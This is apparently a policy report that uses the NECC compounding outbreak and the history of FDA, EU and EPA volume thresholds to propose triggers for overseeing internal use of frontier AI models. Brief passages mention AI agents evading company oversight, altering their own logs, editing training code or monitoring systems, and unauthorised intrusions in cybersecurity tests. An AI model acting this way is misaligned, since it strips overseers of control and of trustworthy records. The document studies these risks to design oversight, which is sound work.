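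In its reply, New England Compounding Center (2007) noted that the FDA had not contacted it since closing the inspection about 23 months earlier. The firm also relied on a Texas court's August 2006 ruling that compounded drugs were exempt from new-drug approval, described in the FDA's *Medical Center Pharmacy v. Mukasey* (2008). The government's appeal in that case was pending for most of the next 22 months, until the Fifth Circuit ruled. In October 2008 the FDA (2008) answered, apologised for the delay and repeated its threat. It promised to check NECC's practices at a future inspection, but did not inspect the firm again before the outbreak.

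Other states kept complaining about NECC. In April 2011, Colorado ordered it to stop supplying drugs there without prescriptions for specific patients. In July 2012, a Colorado inspector found more NECC products in a hospital and wrote to the director of the Massachusetts board, who forwarded the complaint to colleagues but ordered no investigation. Massachusetts' interim health commissioner later acknowledged that quick action that month could have stopped shipment of about a third of the contaminated drug.

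### How bulk orders passed as prescriptions

NECC's legal status depended on prescriptions, so bulk orders needed patients' names. In April 2004 a pharmacist in Wisconsin complained that an NECC salesman had offered a clinic an anaesthetic cream and said the clinic could put a staff member's name on the prescription. According to the complaint, the salesman said other institutions had used a nurse's name, and that the clinic could give the cream to anyone once it arrived.

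That September, Cadden told inspectors that he made trypan blue, an unapproved dye, only when he received a prescription for a particular patient, and that he had none in stock. An inspector noticed a drawer labeled with the dye's name and found 189 vials inside. When Massachusetts asked for the prescriptions, Cadden said he regretted that his staff had missed "invalid patient names" and promised to verify names in future. Yet in 2007, he told the FDA that he did not know where the agency had got the allegation about staff names.

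By 2012 NECC was accepting lists of patients that clinics drew up to obtain its products. The lists paired names with doses but were not individual prescriptions. State investigators concluded that the firm had been sending large batches to clinics for general use. Comparing a few of the names with the clinics' treatment records would probably have revealed this years earlier.

### Whether the rule or its enforcement failed

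The usual lesson of the case is that the compounding exemption had no working limit on scale. At the April 2013 hearing, FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg said that large "outsourcers" supplying hospitals had outgrown the legal framework, and that applying the manufacturers' rules to them in full could cause drug shortages. Compounders did not have to register with the FDA or tell it about patients' bad reactions. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Testimony on the Safety of Compounding Pharmacies* (2013) similarly placed compounding in a "grey zone" between state and federal oversight.

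The February 2003 meeting is good evidence for this view. The officials had found bacteria in NECC's vials and knew it planned to sell nationwide, but they still classed it as a compounder. A clear limit on volume might have settled the question. The advertising ban might have helped too, since many of other states' complaints were about NECC's salesmanship, but the Supreme Court had struck it down. Congress adopted none of the alternatives the Court had suggested before the outbreak. Hamburg regretted not asking for a new law sooner, and said many FDA staff had feared Congress would weaken the existing one.

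Others blamed lax enforcement. Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually favours stronger regulation, called the outbreak "completely avoidable" under the FDA's existing powers. *Compound Fracture*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, also concluded that the FDA had failed to use the authority it had. According to American Medical News (2013), Republican committee staff found that planned inspections and enforcement "were repeatedly delayed and ultimately canceled".

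The documents support them. In October 2011 an FDA office wrote that it had suspended inspections of compounders until some months after the new guidance was final, though Hamburg said staff still responded to specific problems. The FDA's New England director had told his investigators not to bother inspecting compounders if the agency wasn't going to act on violations. After the outbreak, the FDA carried out more than 55 inspections in a few months under the same law. Hamburg conceded that the agency should have used its existing powers more aggressively.

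Those later inspections also exposed gaps in the FDA's powers. Some firms refused to give inspectors access or records, and in two cases the FDA had to obtain warrants and bring US marshals, which delayed the inspections by days to weeks. The FDA had chosen which firms to inspect based on past concerns, state reports and the news, so it could easily have missed a dangerous firm that nobody had complained about.

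NECC was not such a firm, so the enforcement account explains its case better. Massachusetts had investigated at least twelve complaints about NECC or Cadden and could have revoked the firm's licence for sterility failures regardless of its size. NECC was also already outside the exemption because it shipped bulk orders without individual prescriptions. The missing limit matters more for the industry as a whole, because the FDA did not know which pharmacies had grown large or what they were making.

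The weak rule also contributed to weak enforcement. John Taylor, a senior FDA lawyer, testified that staff had feared losing in court and being left with even less authority. A numerical limit would have made such cases easier to win, but the FDA would also have needed a right to see the records that Cadden withheld in 2002.

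## The volume limits set for compounders and what they achieved

Federal law already limited how much a compounder could ship across state lines when NECC was supplying customers in 23 states. Congress set that limit in 1997, as one of the conditions of section 503A, but the FDA has never enforced it. Regulators and legislators have since tried several other thresholds, some of which capped what a pharmacy could sell, while others only triggered a reporting requirement.

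### The 5 percent limit

In states without an FDA agreement, a pharmacy's out-of-state sales of compounded drugs may not exceed 5 percent of its "total prescription orders dispensed or distributed". The U.S. Code (2011), the official collection of federal statutes, had this wording a year before the outbreak, and the U.S. Code (2013) kept it.

Counting sales across state lines makes sense because a state pharmacy board is most likely to hear about a bad drug when the patients live in its own state. FDA's *Memorandum of Understanding Addressing Certain Distributions of Compounded Drugs* explains that when a compounder ships to many states, gathering reports of harm and connecting them to the compounder can be difficult.

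But a percentage is a poor measure of how many patients are exposed. Take two invented pharmacies:

| | Large pharmacy | Small pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| All prescription orders in a year | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Compounded orders sent out of state | 20,000 | 500 |
| Share of all orders | 4 percent | 50 percent |
| Most it could send under the limit | 25,000 | 50 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The large pharmacy ships 40 times as many compounded orders as the small one and keeps its exemption.

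The small pharmacy could also pass without shipping any less. The total includes ordinary prescriptions as well as compounded ones, so the owner could take over a drugstore that fills 9,000 ordinary prescriptions a year. The 500 out-of-state orders would then be 5 percent of 10,000. Any rule based on a share, including one for AI, has this weakness because a company can lower the share by adding to the total.

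### What Congress changed in 2013

The Drug Quality and Security Act, which Congress passed in November 2013 in response to the outbreak, kept the 5 percent limit unchanged and added no cap on volume. It deleted the advertising ban that the Supreme Court had struck down, which settled the dispute between the appeals courts over whether the rest of section 503A was valid.

An earlier Senate bill would have gone further. It created a category of "compounding manufacturers" for firms that make sterile products without a prescription, or before one arrives, and sell them across state lines. Any firm that did this would have been in the category, whether or not it wanted to be, and BioCentury's *Committee sends bill on compounding, drug tracing to full Senate* reports that it would have faced stricter FDA regulation. The House and Senate then agreed on a weaker version that made FDA regulation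 voluntary for large compounders, according to Citeline's *Compounding Deal In Congress Allows Voluntary FDA Oversight Of Large-Scale Facilities*.

That version became section 503B. A compounder that registers as an outsourcing facility may supply hospitals and clinics in bulk, without a prescription for each patient. In return, it must pay fees, follow good manufacturing practice, report patients' bad reactions and accept federal inspections. Citeline noted that accepting inspection might give a compounder a market advantage, presumably because hospitals would rather buy from inspected firms.

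The new category covers firms that fall between exempt pharmacies and drug manufacturers. No firm has to join because of its size, so a large pharmacy that meets the section 503A conditions can stay exempt. A firm that sells in bulk without registering breaks the law, as NECC did, but the FDA still has to find it.

Few firms have joined. For most of the time since 2013, the FDA's register has listed fewer than a hundred facilities.

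Registration does bring in inspectors, and they have found serious problems. In August 2024 they visited the Houston outsourcing facility of Empower, a large compounder, which began recalling some of its products after the visit, according to Fierce Pharma's *Texas outsourcer in Lilly's compounded tirzepatide lawsuit hit with FDA warning letter*. FDA sent its warning letter, *Empower Clinic Services, LLC dba Empower Pharma* (2025), about seven months after the inspection. Inspectors finished at ProRx in Pennsylvania on 19 September 2025, and FDA sent that company a warning letter, *ProRx LLC* (2026), 200 days later.

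These responses were much faster than the warning letter to NECC, which took the FDA more than two years. The two letters show that signing up for federal standards does not guarantee that a firm meets them. They can't show how a typical facility performs, because the FDA sends such letters only to firms it believes have broken the rules.

### Defining "inordinate amounts"

In 1997 Congress also told the FDA to write a standard agreement that states could sign. A state that signed would investigate complaints from patients in other states and deal with pharmacies that shipped "inordinate amounts" of compounded drugs out of state. In exchange, its pharmacies would be exempt from the 5 percent limit. Congress did not define "inordinate amounts", and the FDA took more than twenty years to settle on a definition.

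| Version | "Inordinate" level of out-of-state sales | Cap or reporting trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 draft | 20 percent of all prescriptions | Cap |
| 2015 draft | 30 percent in a calendar month | Cap, with states agreeing to act against pharmacies that exceeded it |
| 2018 revised draft | More than 50 percent | Reporting trigger |
| 2020 final | More than 50 percent of compounded orders in a calendar year | Reporting trigger, with states telling the FDA within 30 days |

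The 2015 draft drew more than 3,000 comments, many of them critical of the 30 percent limit. Mulero reports in *FDA Revises Draft Compounded Drug MoU for Collaboration With States* (2018) that the FDA responded by dropping the requirement that states act against pharmacies that exceeded the limit. States would only identify these pharmacies and send the FDA information about them. The FDA said it wanted to balance the risk to patients against the needs of those who depend on compounded drugs, and to give states flexibility.

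The final agreement kept that approach. Oakes (2020) writes in *FDA addresses interstate distribution of compounded drugs in new MOU* that the 50 percent level "merely triggers the information-sharing requirements". A pharmacy above it could keep shipping as much as before. At the time, the FDA expected 45 states to sign.

So the percentage rose as the consequence became milder. A regulator can set a reporting level low, because filing a report harms a pharmacy much less than losing its business. The FDA instead chose a high level for a light duty, perhaps because state boards would have to do the counting. Even so, Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding's *Compounding MOU* (2020), a brief from the compounders' trade association, argued that the FDA had underestimated the administrative burden on states.

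The two figures are also shares of different totals. The 5 percent limit from 1997 is a share of all the prescriptions a pharmacy fills, while the 50 percent threshold in the 2020 agreement is a share of only the compounded ones. If the large pharmacy in the earlier example compounds 30,000 of its 500,000 orders, it sends two thirds of its compounded orders out of state, so its state would report it to the FDA. If the small pharmacy compounds all 1,000 of its orders, it sends exactly half of them out of state, and its state would not report it because the threshold is more than half. The results are reversed under the 5 percent limit, which only the small pharmacy exceeds.

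The newer measure is harder to dilute, since buying an ordinary drugstore wouldn't change it, but it is still a share. If the large pharmacy compounded another 15,000 orders for patients in its own state, its out-of-state share would fall to 44 percent and the state would have nothing to report, even though the pharmacy was compounding more.

None of this is in force. For years the FDA said it would not enforce the 5 percent limit until it had finished the agreement and given states time to sign, a position that RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported again during the pandemic. Waiting made some sense, because Congress had offered states a choice they could not make until there was an agreement to sign. But it meant that enforcing a limit already complete and usable in the statute depended on the FDA finishing an agreement that was much harder to draft.

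The FDA announced the final agreement in the Federal Register (2020) on 27 October 2020 and gave states a year to decide whether to sign it. Several compounding pharmacies soon sued. In September 2021 a federal court in Washington sent the agreement back to the FDA, which had to either certify that the agreement would not have a significant economic effect on small businesses or analyse that effect. The court's objection was procedural, and it did not require a different percentage.

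The FDA decided to write a full regulation, with public comment. It suspended the 2020 agreement and told signatory states that it did not expect them to carry it out. It also postponed enforcement of the 5 percent limit, first to October 2022 and then until a final rule takes effect and the agency publishes an updated agreement. That was still its position in August 2026, almost 29 years after Congress set the limit.

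So nobody knows whether a 5 percent limit prevents harm. We can learn more from the record about how a limit can fail before it takes effect, through an undefined term, a long negotiation with fifty states and a successful lawsuit over paperwork.

### Four prescriptions a month

Section 503A separately bars pharmacies from making copies of marketed drugs "regularly or in inordinate amounts". Without a restriction like this, a pharmacy could sell a cheap version of any approved drug without paying for approval.

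In guidance published in 2018, the FDA said it did not intend to act against a pharmacy for filling four or fewer prescriptions for a particular copy in a calendar month. This is a safe harbour, so a pharmacy that fills a fifth has not automatically broken the law. FDA Law Blog's *The Government’s Warning Shot?* points out that the guidance is not binding. The statute also barely defines "essentially a copy", so which drugs count is open to argument.

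A fixed count avoids the main problem with a share, which is that the limit rises with a pharmacy's total orders. The pharmacy with 500,000 orders and the pharmacy with 1,000 can each make four copies a month, and neither can raise that limit by filling more ordinary prescriptions. An inspector can check compliance from one month's records for one drug. But the limit applies to each pharmacy separately, so an owner with ten pharmacies could make forty copies a month.

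Two exceptions to the volume limit matter more than the limit itself, and neither caps quantity. First, compounders may copy a drug while it is on the FDA's list of drugs in short supply. Second, a drug does not count as a copy if the pharmacist has changed it for a particular patient and the prescriber determines that the change makes a significant difference to that patient. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA expects the prescriber to document the difference on the prescription (Pharmacy Times, 2026).

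### Mass-produced weight-loss drugs

Both exceptions became very important with GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity by imitating a gut hormone. The best known are semaglutide, from Novo Nordisk, and tirzepatide, from Eli Lilly. Demand exceeded supply, the drugs went onto the shortage list, and compounders began to copy them on a large scale.

Novo Nordisk estimated that 1 million people were taking a compounded GLP-1 in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*. The company competes with compounders and has repeatedly blamed them for slowing its growth, so its estimate may be biased. But even a much lower figure could be far beyond what the FDA's allowance was meant for. If a million patients each filled one prescription a month, and each pharmacy filled no more than four, it would take 250,000 pharmacies to supply them,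 several times as many as the United States has.

The shortage exception worked as Congress intended, since patients could get a drug when its manufacturers could not supply enough of it. It also let an industry form in a few years, with factories, telehealth websites and customers who renewed every month. When the shortages ended, the industry had good reasons to look for another legal basis for selling the drug.

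By the spring of 2025 the FDA had taken semaglutide and tirzepatide off the shortage list, which removed the main legal basis for copying them (Orrick, *FDA Moves to Shut the Door on Large-Scale Compounding of GLP-1 Drugs*, 2026). In July 2026 nearly one in five patients was still taking a compounded version (Bilodeau, *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market*, 2026).

Many sellers had moved to the exception for individual patients. On 18 September 2026 the FDA sent Empower another warning letter, this time about its pharmacy. Pitts (2026) describes the letter in *The Vitamin Alibi*, an opinion piece strongly critical of the company. The letter named three products that appeared to be essentially copies of approved drugs, two combining tirzepatide with vitamin B3 and one combining semaglutide with vitamin B12. Empower said that the combinations met individual patients' needs.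 Inspectors found that some prescriptions documented no significant difference for the patient, while others repeated the same justification across patients.

NECC had used patients' names to make bulk orders look like individual prescriptions. In Empower's case the question was whether the medical reasons were specific to each patient, which is harder to check. An inspector can use a clinic's records to check whether a named patient exists. But to reject a medical reason, the FDA has to dispute a doctor's judgment, and it has a strong case only when the wording is missing or obviously copied.

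The CBS News report *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* says the FDA accused the pharmacy of making copies in "inordinate amounts", the phrase used in the 1997 law. The FDA is therefore at least using the limit on copying, unlike the limit on out-of-state sales. The inspectors also found insanitary conditions that could have contaminated supposedly sterile products, though Pitts acknowledges that this does not prove any vial was contaminated.

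Empower's letter was one of many in 2026. The FDA sent 30 in March, including one to GenoGenix, after three people had gone to the emergency room after using its products. Foley & Lardner's *FDA Clarifies Policies for Pharmacy Compounders of GLP-1 Products* (2026) summarises the FDA's 1 April statement on when compounded drugs qualify for the exemptions. In June the FDA sent 25 more letters, to telehealth companies. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that some of these companies had told customers that their drugs came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy". The June letters were about what the companies told patients, not how much they sold.

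The agency has also proposed keeping semaglutide, tirzepatide and a third GLP-1, liraglutide, off the list of bulk ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use. Orrick notes that this would not directly change the rules for section 503A pharmacies, which do not rely on that list. The proposal would therefore most restrict the compounders that have agreed to federal inspection and manufacturing standards, while an exempt pharmacy could still make a modified version if a prescriber vouched for it. Because registration is voluntary, this difference would give a company that wants to sell these drugs a reason to do so through a pharmacy instead of a registered facility, and Empower operates both kinds of business.

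Defenders of compounders say that compounding gives more people access to treatment at lower prices, and that some patients need a different formulation. *'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports both sides of that debate from a health industry conference in November. The price argument has weakened because the government's TrumpRx website was listing semaglutide injections at $199 to $349 a month by March 2026, down from $1,349, according to Pharmacy Times.

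Many patients probably also misunderstand what they are buying. Pitts cites a survey in which 71 percent of women wrongly believed that sellers had to test compounded GLP-1s and prove them safe before selling them. He also cites a study of 79 websites selling the drugs. Fewer than half disclosed that the drugs lacked FDA approval, and more than a third stated or implied that they were approved.

Federal policy has moved in more than one direction. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, said it would let small compounding pharmacies make six peptides that the FDA has not approved. Lupkin (2026) reports in *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* that even this may not meet demand. If so, the small pharmacies will have a strong reason to grow, as GLP-1 compounders did.

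### Bills to cap copies

Some members of Congress have tried to replace "regularly or in inordinate amounts" with a number. The SAFE Drugs Act, which has versions in both chambers, would originally have barred a section 503A pharmacy from copying any one drug more than 20 times in a month (Senate HELP Committee, *S. 3794, SAFE Drugs Act*, 2026, a summary of the Senate bill as introduced). Supporters hoped a fixed number would spare the FDA litigation over what the phrase means.

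The bill's cap of twenty was five times the FDA's allowance, but the bill was stricter in other ways. The cap would have been law, whereas the allowance is only a statement of how the FDA intends to use its discretion. The bill's definition of a commercially available drug also made no exception for drugs in shortage, so the cap would have applied even when patients had no other source.

Pharmacists objected mainly to that. A joint letter from the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding (2026) and another pharmacists' association called the cap rigid and said that it ignored emergencies and medical need. In a later appeal, the Alliance asked its members to imagine a sick child who needs an antibiotic in short supply and is patient number 21. This is a good objection to applying the cap during a shortage, but a much weaker one at other times, when the child could take the approved drug. *Recent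 State and Federal Legislative Developments Affecting Drug Compounding*, an analysis by the law firm Frier Levitt, added that the House version would displace the FDA's long-standing discretion and raise the cost of compliance.

The cap would not have dealt with the vitamin combinations directly. A drug still did not count as a copy if the prescriber determined that a change made a significant difference to the patient, so a seller with enough cooperative prescribers could have gone well past 20.

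The original bill used two other thresholds. If a pharmacy made a drug containing a commercially available ingredient more than 20 times in a month for patients in other states, it would have to report its monthly figures to the FDA once a year. An outsourcing facility that compounded any drug more than 100 times in a year would count as "large-scale", and the FDA would have to inspect it before it first compounded a drug and at least every two years afterwards.

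The summary does not explain what counts as compounding a drug once. If each prescription counts, almost every facility would pass the threshold of 100 within days and be classed as large-scale. If each batch counts, a facility could make 100 batches the size of NECC's contaminated lots, about 590,000 doses in all, and stay under the threshold.

On 22 July 2026 the Senate health committee approved an amended bill by 17 votes to 5 and sent it to the full Senate. The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding told its members that the amendment had removed the definitions section, which had contained the cap. *Senate HELP Committee Advances Sen. Banks' SAFE Drugs Act* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks' office, also lists no cap among the bill's main provisions. A week after the vote, *Why the SAFE Drugs Act Matters for Americans' Health*, from the manufacturers' group NAM, still described a monthly limit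 on copies, but it was quoting a news article that may have described the original text.

The amended bill would require pharmacies to label compounded drugs clearly and to report serious harm to patients. Pharmacies that ship "significant volumes" across state lines would also have to report how much they compound. The committee kept the duty to report and appears to have dropped the cap, as the FDA did in 2018.

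## How far the compounding comparison holds for AI

Most of the problems with the compounding limits had little to do with drugs. Pharmacies described their own business to regulators who could not see how much the pharmacies produced, and they kept the same legal status as they grew. Internal AI use shares these features to varying degrees.

| Feature | Compounding | Internal use of frontier models |
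|---|---|---|
| Reason for light oversight | Small batches, with a doctor and a pharmacist responsible for each patient | Expert staff who can check a model's work before it reaches the public |
| Growth within one legal category | NECC had eight employees in 2002 and customers in 23 states by 2012, and still called itself a pharmacy | During summer 2026 OpenAI's agents went from working fewer hours than its staff to three times as many, with no change in the company's legal status |
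| What the regulator sees | No federal registration or production figures | Summaries that the developer writes |
| Who classifies the activity | NECC told the FDA that it was a compounder | The developer judges whether its use is "extensive" |

Compounding and internal AI use differ most in the reasons for light oversight. Congress considered compounding and exempted it on written conditions, which NECC then broke. No legislature has exempted internal AI use on similar terms. Kwon and Casper attribute this gap to product law, under which duties usually begin when goods reach the market. An AI rule would therefore have to create most of its limits from scratch. But close supervision has weakened in both cases. At 3.1 agent-hours for every staff hour, an employee who only checked agents' work would have about 19 minutes to review each hour of it.

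Internal AI use is harder for regulators to see than compounding was. Customers and other states' pharmacy boards complained about NECC for years, whereas the main user of an internal model is the company that built it. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an AI regulator could watch all of them. The FDA had to guess which to inspect among the tens of thousands of US pharmacies that could compound drugs.

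The last row describes an incentive, but the two industries' conduct differs. NECC accepted false patient names, while there is no public evidence that an AI developer has disguised deployment as testing. Still, it is easier for an inspector to check whether a patient exists than whether a use is "extensive".

### Harm and volume

If a pharmacy ships twice as many doses from the same dirty room, roughly twice as many people are likely to fall ill. The expected number of illnesses is the number of doses times the chance that a dose is contaminated and makes someone ill. A cap on NECC's doses would have limited the number of victims, although one bad batch could still have harmed thousands.

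The harm an AI agent can do depends much more on what it can reach than on how long it runs. Suppose one company runs 1,000 agents that reformat documents in a sealed environment, and another runs a single agent that can edit the code used to train its next model. If all of them run around the clock, the first company logs 24,000 agent-hours a day and the second logs 24. The first company would reach a trigger set at 50,000 agent-hours on the third day, and the second would reach it after more than five years.

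This weakens any trigger based on volume alone. A safe harbour for small quantities, like the FDA's allowance of four copies a month, would be especially risky for AI because it would exempt a single agent from oversight.

Volume still matters, because more work means more chances for a rare failure. Anthropic found about one unauthorised intrusion per 23,500 runs in its cybersecurity tests. At that rate, a company doing 1,000 runs a day would average one intrusion about every 24 days, and a company doing 100,000 would average about four a day. Ordinary office work is probably much safer than a cyberattack test, but incidents would still increase with the number of runs unless safeguards improved.

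### Models that stay inside the company

Compounded drugs leave the pharmacy in shipments that each have a recipient and usually an invoice, and the limits on out-of-state sales relied on drugs crossing a state border. An AI model may never leave its developer, so a threshold based on sales, customers or public release could miss it. The model's work does leave the developer, in products and later models, but a trigger at that stage comes after the internal use it was supposed to govern.

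Outsiders also cannot take an internal model away and test it, whereas FDA scientists could open 50 of NECC's vials without the company's help. The investigators at OpenAI could not run the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. Oversight that starts after an incident therefore needs to require the developer to preserve the model and let investigators run it.

In some ways internal models are easier to control than drugs. They run on computers that can log every hour of their work, which could give an auditor a better record than NECC's prescriptions did, provided the models can't alter the logs. A developer can also shut a model down in minutes, although finding every change it made to the company's code may take much longer.

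### Models that keep changing

Testing a sealed vial from a suspect batch can still show, weeks later, what went into the other vials. Kwon and Casper describe an AI system that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools every day in February. By March its abilities may have changed a lot, even though no single change looked important. The company could freeze a copy for the regulator to test, but the copy would soon differ from the system staff use.

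Neither a single approval nor a separate count of agent-hours for each model suits such a system. If the trigger were 50,000 agent-hours per model, a developer could run five variants for 12,000 agent-hours each, 60,000 in total, without reaching it. The count should therefore combine all variants of a model. New permissions or tools should also prompt a new check, whatever the count.

### Apollo's survey of other industries

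Other regulators have had to decide when their rules should cover in-house or experimental use. In a 2025 report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues surveyed several safety-critical industries and focused on three.

US law requires a laboratory to register before it may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus, whatever it plans to do with them. A company may make "small quantities" of a new chemical for research, defined as no more than the research reasonably needs. To test-market the chemical, it must apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state the maximum amount it will make, the maximum number of people it will expose and how long the trial will last. Makers of new pesticides need an EPA permit for field tests.

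These rules suit the hazards. A tiny amount of a pathogen can start an outbreak, so the duty begins with possession. The danger from most chemicals depends more on the amount people are exposed to, so limits on quantity make more sense.

The survey is more useful as a source of oversight designs than as evidence for them. Stix and colleagues selected cases where regulators already oversee products before sale, so their examples can't show how common such oversight is or whether it works. They also omit the pesticide permit's exemption for small tests, and they don't cover diagnostic tests that laboratories make for their own use.

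### Laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The FDA long said that these tests were medical devices, which Congress placed under its authority in 1976, but for decades it mostly chose not to enforce the device rules against them. Its reasons resembled the case for compounding, because most of the tests in the 1970s were simple and local laboratories ran them in small numbers for nearby patients.

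The FDA set no limit on how many times a laboratory could run its test. Because patients' samples can travel by courier, a company could serve the whole country from one building. Laboratory testing is closer to internal AI use than compounding is, since it can grow enormously while staying in-house.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule phasing out its restraint over four years. It estimated that the rule would affect nearly 80,000 existing tests at about 1,200 laboratories. Laboratory associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. The court held that these tests are professional services, which fall outside the FDA's authority over devices. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the regulation's earlier wording.

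The court based its decision on the statute, so the FDA might have lost even if it had acted in 1980. But the FDA's delay let a large industry grow up around the exemption, which made any change more expensive and gave more people a reason to fight it.

People disagree about whether the exemption has served patients well. Another federal programme certifies and inspects the laboratories but does not review each test's medical value before use. In 2015 the FDA published 20 case studies of tests that it said had harmed or could have harmed patients. Defenders of the exemption point to February 2020, when laboratories needed the FDA's emergency authorisation before using their own coronavirus tests, a requirement that slowed testing early in the pandemic.

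### Europe's "industrial scale" limit

EU law exempts devices that a hospital or laboratory makes and uses itself from most medical device rules, unless it makes them on an "industrial scale". Neither device regulation defines the term. *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), from the MDCG, a group representing the member states, calls for a case-by-case judgment based on factors such as production volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process. It adds that analysing a large number of patient samples does not automatically make a test industrial.

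Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, is more specific. Its *In-house medical devices (according to MedDO)* interprets the limit to mean that an institution may not make more of a diagnostic device than it needs itself. MDCG similarly says that production should not exceed the estimated number of devices required. This keeps a hospital from becoming a supplier to others, but it would not limit how many agent-hours an AI developer uses internally, because all of that use meets the developer's own demand.

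A hospital also may not transfer an in-house device to another legal entity. This rule is clearer, but it doesn't limit size either, because one legal entity can run several hospitals in different places.

It is hard to tell how well the industrial-scale limit works, partly because regulators have little information about production under the exemption. National authorities can ask an institution how many units it has made and why, but the EU rules do not require it to report this unless asked. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, lacked this information too. According to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, the MHRA asked in a survey whether anyone was making exempt devices at an "industrial scale", a term it had introduced for the survey.

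Laboratories have complained about the wider rules. LabMed's *EFLM position statement on IVDR revision* describes certification bottlenecks and test shortages that affect both commercial and in-house diagnostics. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed letting institutions share in-house diagnostics in some cases and dropping the requirement to show that no equivalent product on the market would meet patients' needs. According to the Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), member states were still examining the proposal and the European Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027.

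### Ten acres of pesticide

The US pesticide rule has a much clearer limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), a company can usually test an unregistered pesticide without a permit on up to 10 acres of land, or 1 acre of water, for each pest. The company must not expect any pest control benefit from the test. It must also destroy the treated crops or feed them only to experimental animals, unless regulators have approved residues of the pesticide in food.

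Test fields are easy to measure and hard to hide. The acreage limit is cumulative, so a company can't avoid it by splitting one trial into many small plots. It could still use 50 acres in total by testing against five pests at different times, but if it tested against all five at once in the same place, the limit would be 10 acres.

The EPA can also require a permit below the limit if it decides that a particular pesticide needs closer oversight, after giving the developer a chance to object. A company that isn't sure whether it needs a permit can ask the agency.

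The presumption that most small tests need no permit dates from 1975, which suggests that the approach is workable but not that 10 acres is the right limit. According to a proposal prepared for SFIREG, a group of state pesticide officials, researchers could not easily test potato pesticides with commercial irrigation equipment on so little land. The proposal would allow up to 250 acres per state for some tests under state permits.

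Acreage was a poor measure for some living pesticides because a genetically modified microbe may multiply and spread beyond the first plot. From 1984 the EPA required notice before even small field tests of genetically altered or non-native microbes. The EPA's *Microbial Pesticides; Experimental Use Permits and Notifications* (1994) put a narrower version of this policy into regulation. After receiving notice, the agency has 90 days to approve the test, ask for changes or more information, require a permit, or refuse. Developers do not have to give notice of work in adequately contained facilities, but they must keep records of the containment.

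The EPA considered letting researchers use general criteria to judge whether their own microbes needed review. It chose three yes-or-no criteria instead, including whether someone had deliberately modified the genetic material put into the microbe. Fifteen of the 16 commenters on this question, including several biotechnology companies, preferred that approach. The new rule also required far fewer notices than the old policy, because ten years of reviews had convinced the agency that notices were unnecessary for some kinds of microbe.

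### Lessons for an AI trigger

An AI rule could copy the structure of the pesticide rules, with a volume threshold for ordinary use and a short list of uses that require notice at any volume. The list might include letting an agent edit the code that trains future models or change the system that monitors the agent. Staff should be able to answer yes or no to each item. The list would cover a lone agent whose use falls below the volume threshold, without requiring the regulator to examine every use.

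The EPA's 90-day review would be too slow for most internal AI use. If internal use kept growing at OpenAI's recent rate, it would increase about eightfold in that time. For most uses on the list, the developer could give notice and continue working while the regulator decided whether to intervene. Waiting for permission makes more sense for the few uses where a single failure could be catastrophic or hard to reverse.

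The test-marketing rule for chemicals suggests a way to deal with gradual growth. A developer could state in advance the maximum agent-hours it expects to use, which systems its agents will reach, and for how long. It would then report again before exceeding that plan. Developers would probably overstate their needs to leave themselves room, but the regulator would still learn about the system early and could compare the plan with the logs.

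Developers should have to submit their usage figures without being asked. European authorities have the right to request production numbers, but that right helps only if they know whom to ask. The regulator also needs clear legal authority, including the power to investigate below the threshold when something looks dangerous. It would be best to settle that authority while there are few developers and their work is easier to change. The FDA, by contrast, did not try to assert its authority over laboratory tests until tens of thousands of the tests existed.

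## When current law reaches internal AI use

California and New York have passed laws that mention internal use of frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act probably covers some of it. These laws rely mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model, and they leave much of the rest to the developer's judgment. None of them sets an amount of internal use that triggers outside oversight.

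| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it measures | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Training above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million, "extensive" internal use | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The same as California | The same, plus registration and faster incident reports | A new state office, attorney general |
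| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Whether a model is on the market or in service, and how capable it is | Risk assessment, security, incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Federal bill from 2025 | Training compute, release outside the company | Code, data and weights on request | Department of Energy |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Planned release | Early access for the government | Federal agencies |

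### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training such a model and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year (text reproduced in *SB 53* by GovBuddy, a legislation tracker). Neither figure depends on how many engineers use a model, so neither can be used to tell when internal use has grown too large.

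A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law holds the company to a procedure that the company writes itself, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

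The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule". This duty applies even when internal use is not extensive, so it could begin in the first week a model is used. But the developer only has to summarise the assessments it has made, and its own framework largely determines when it makes them.

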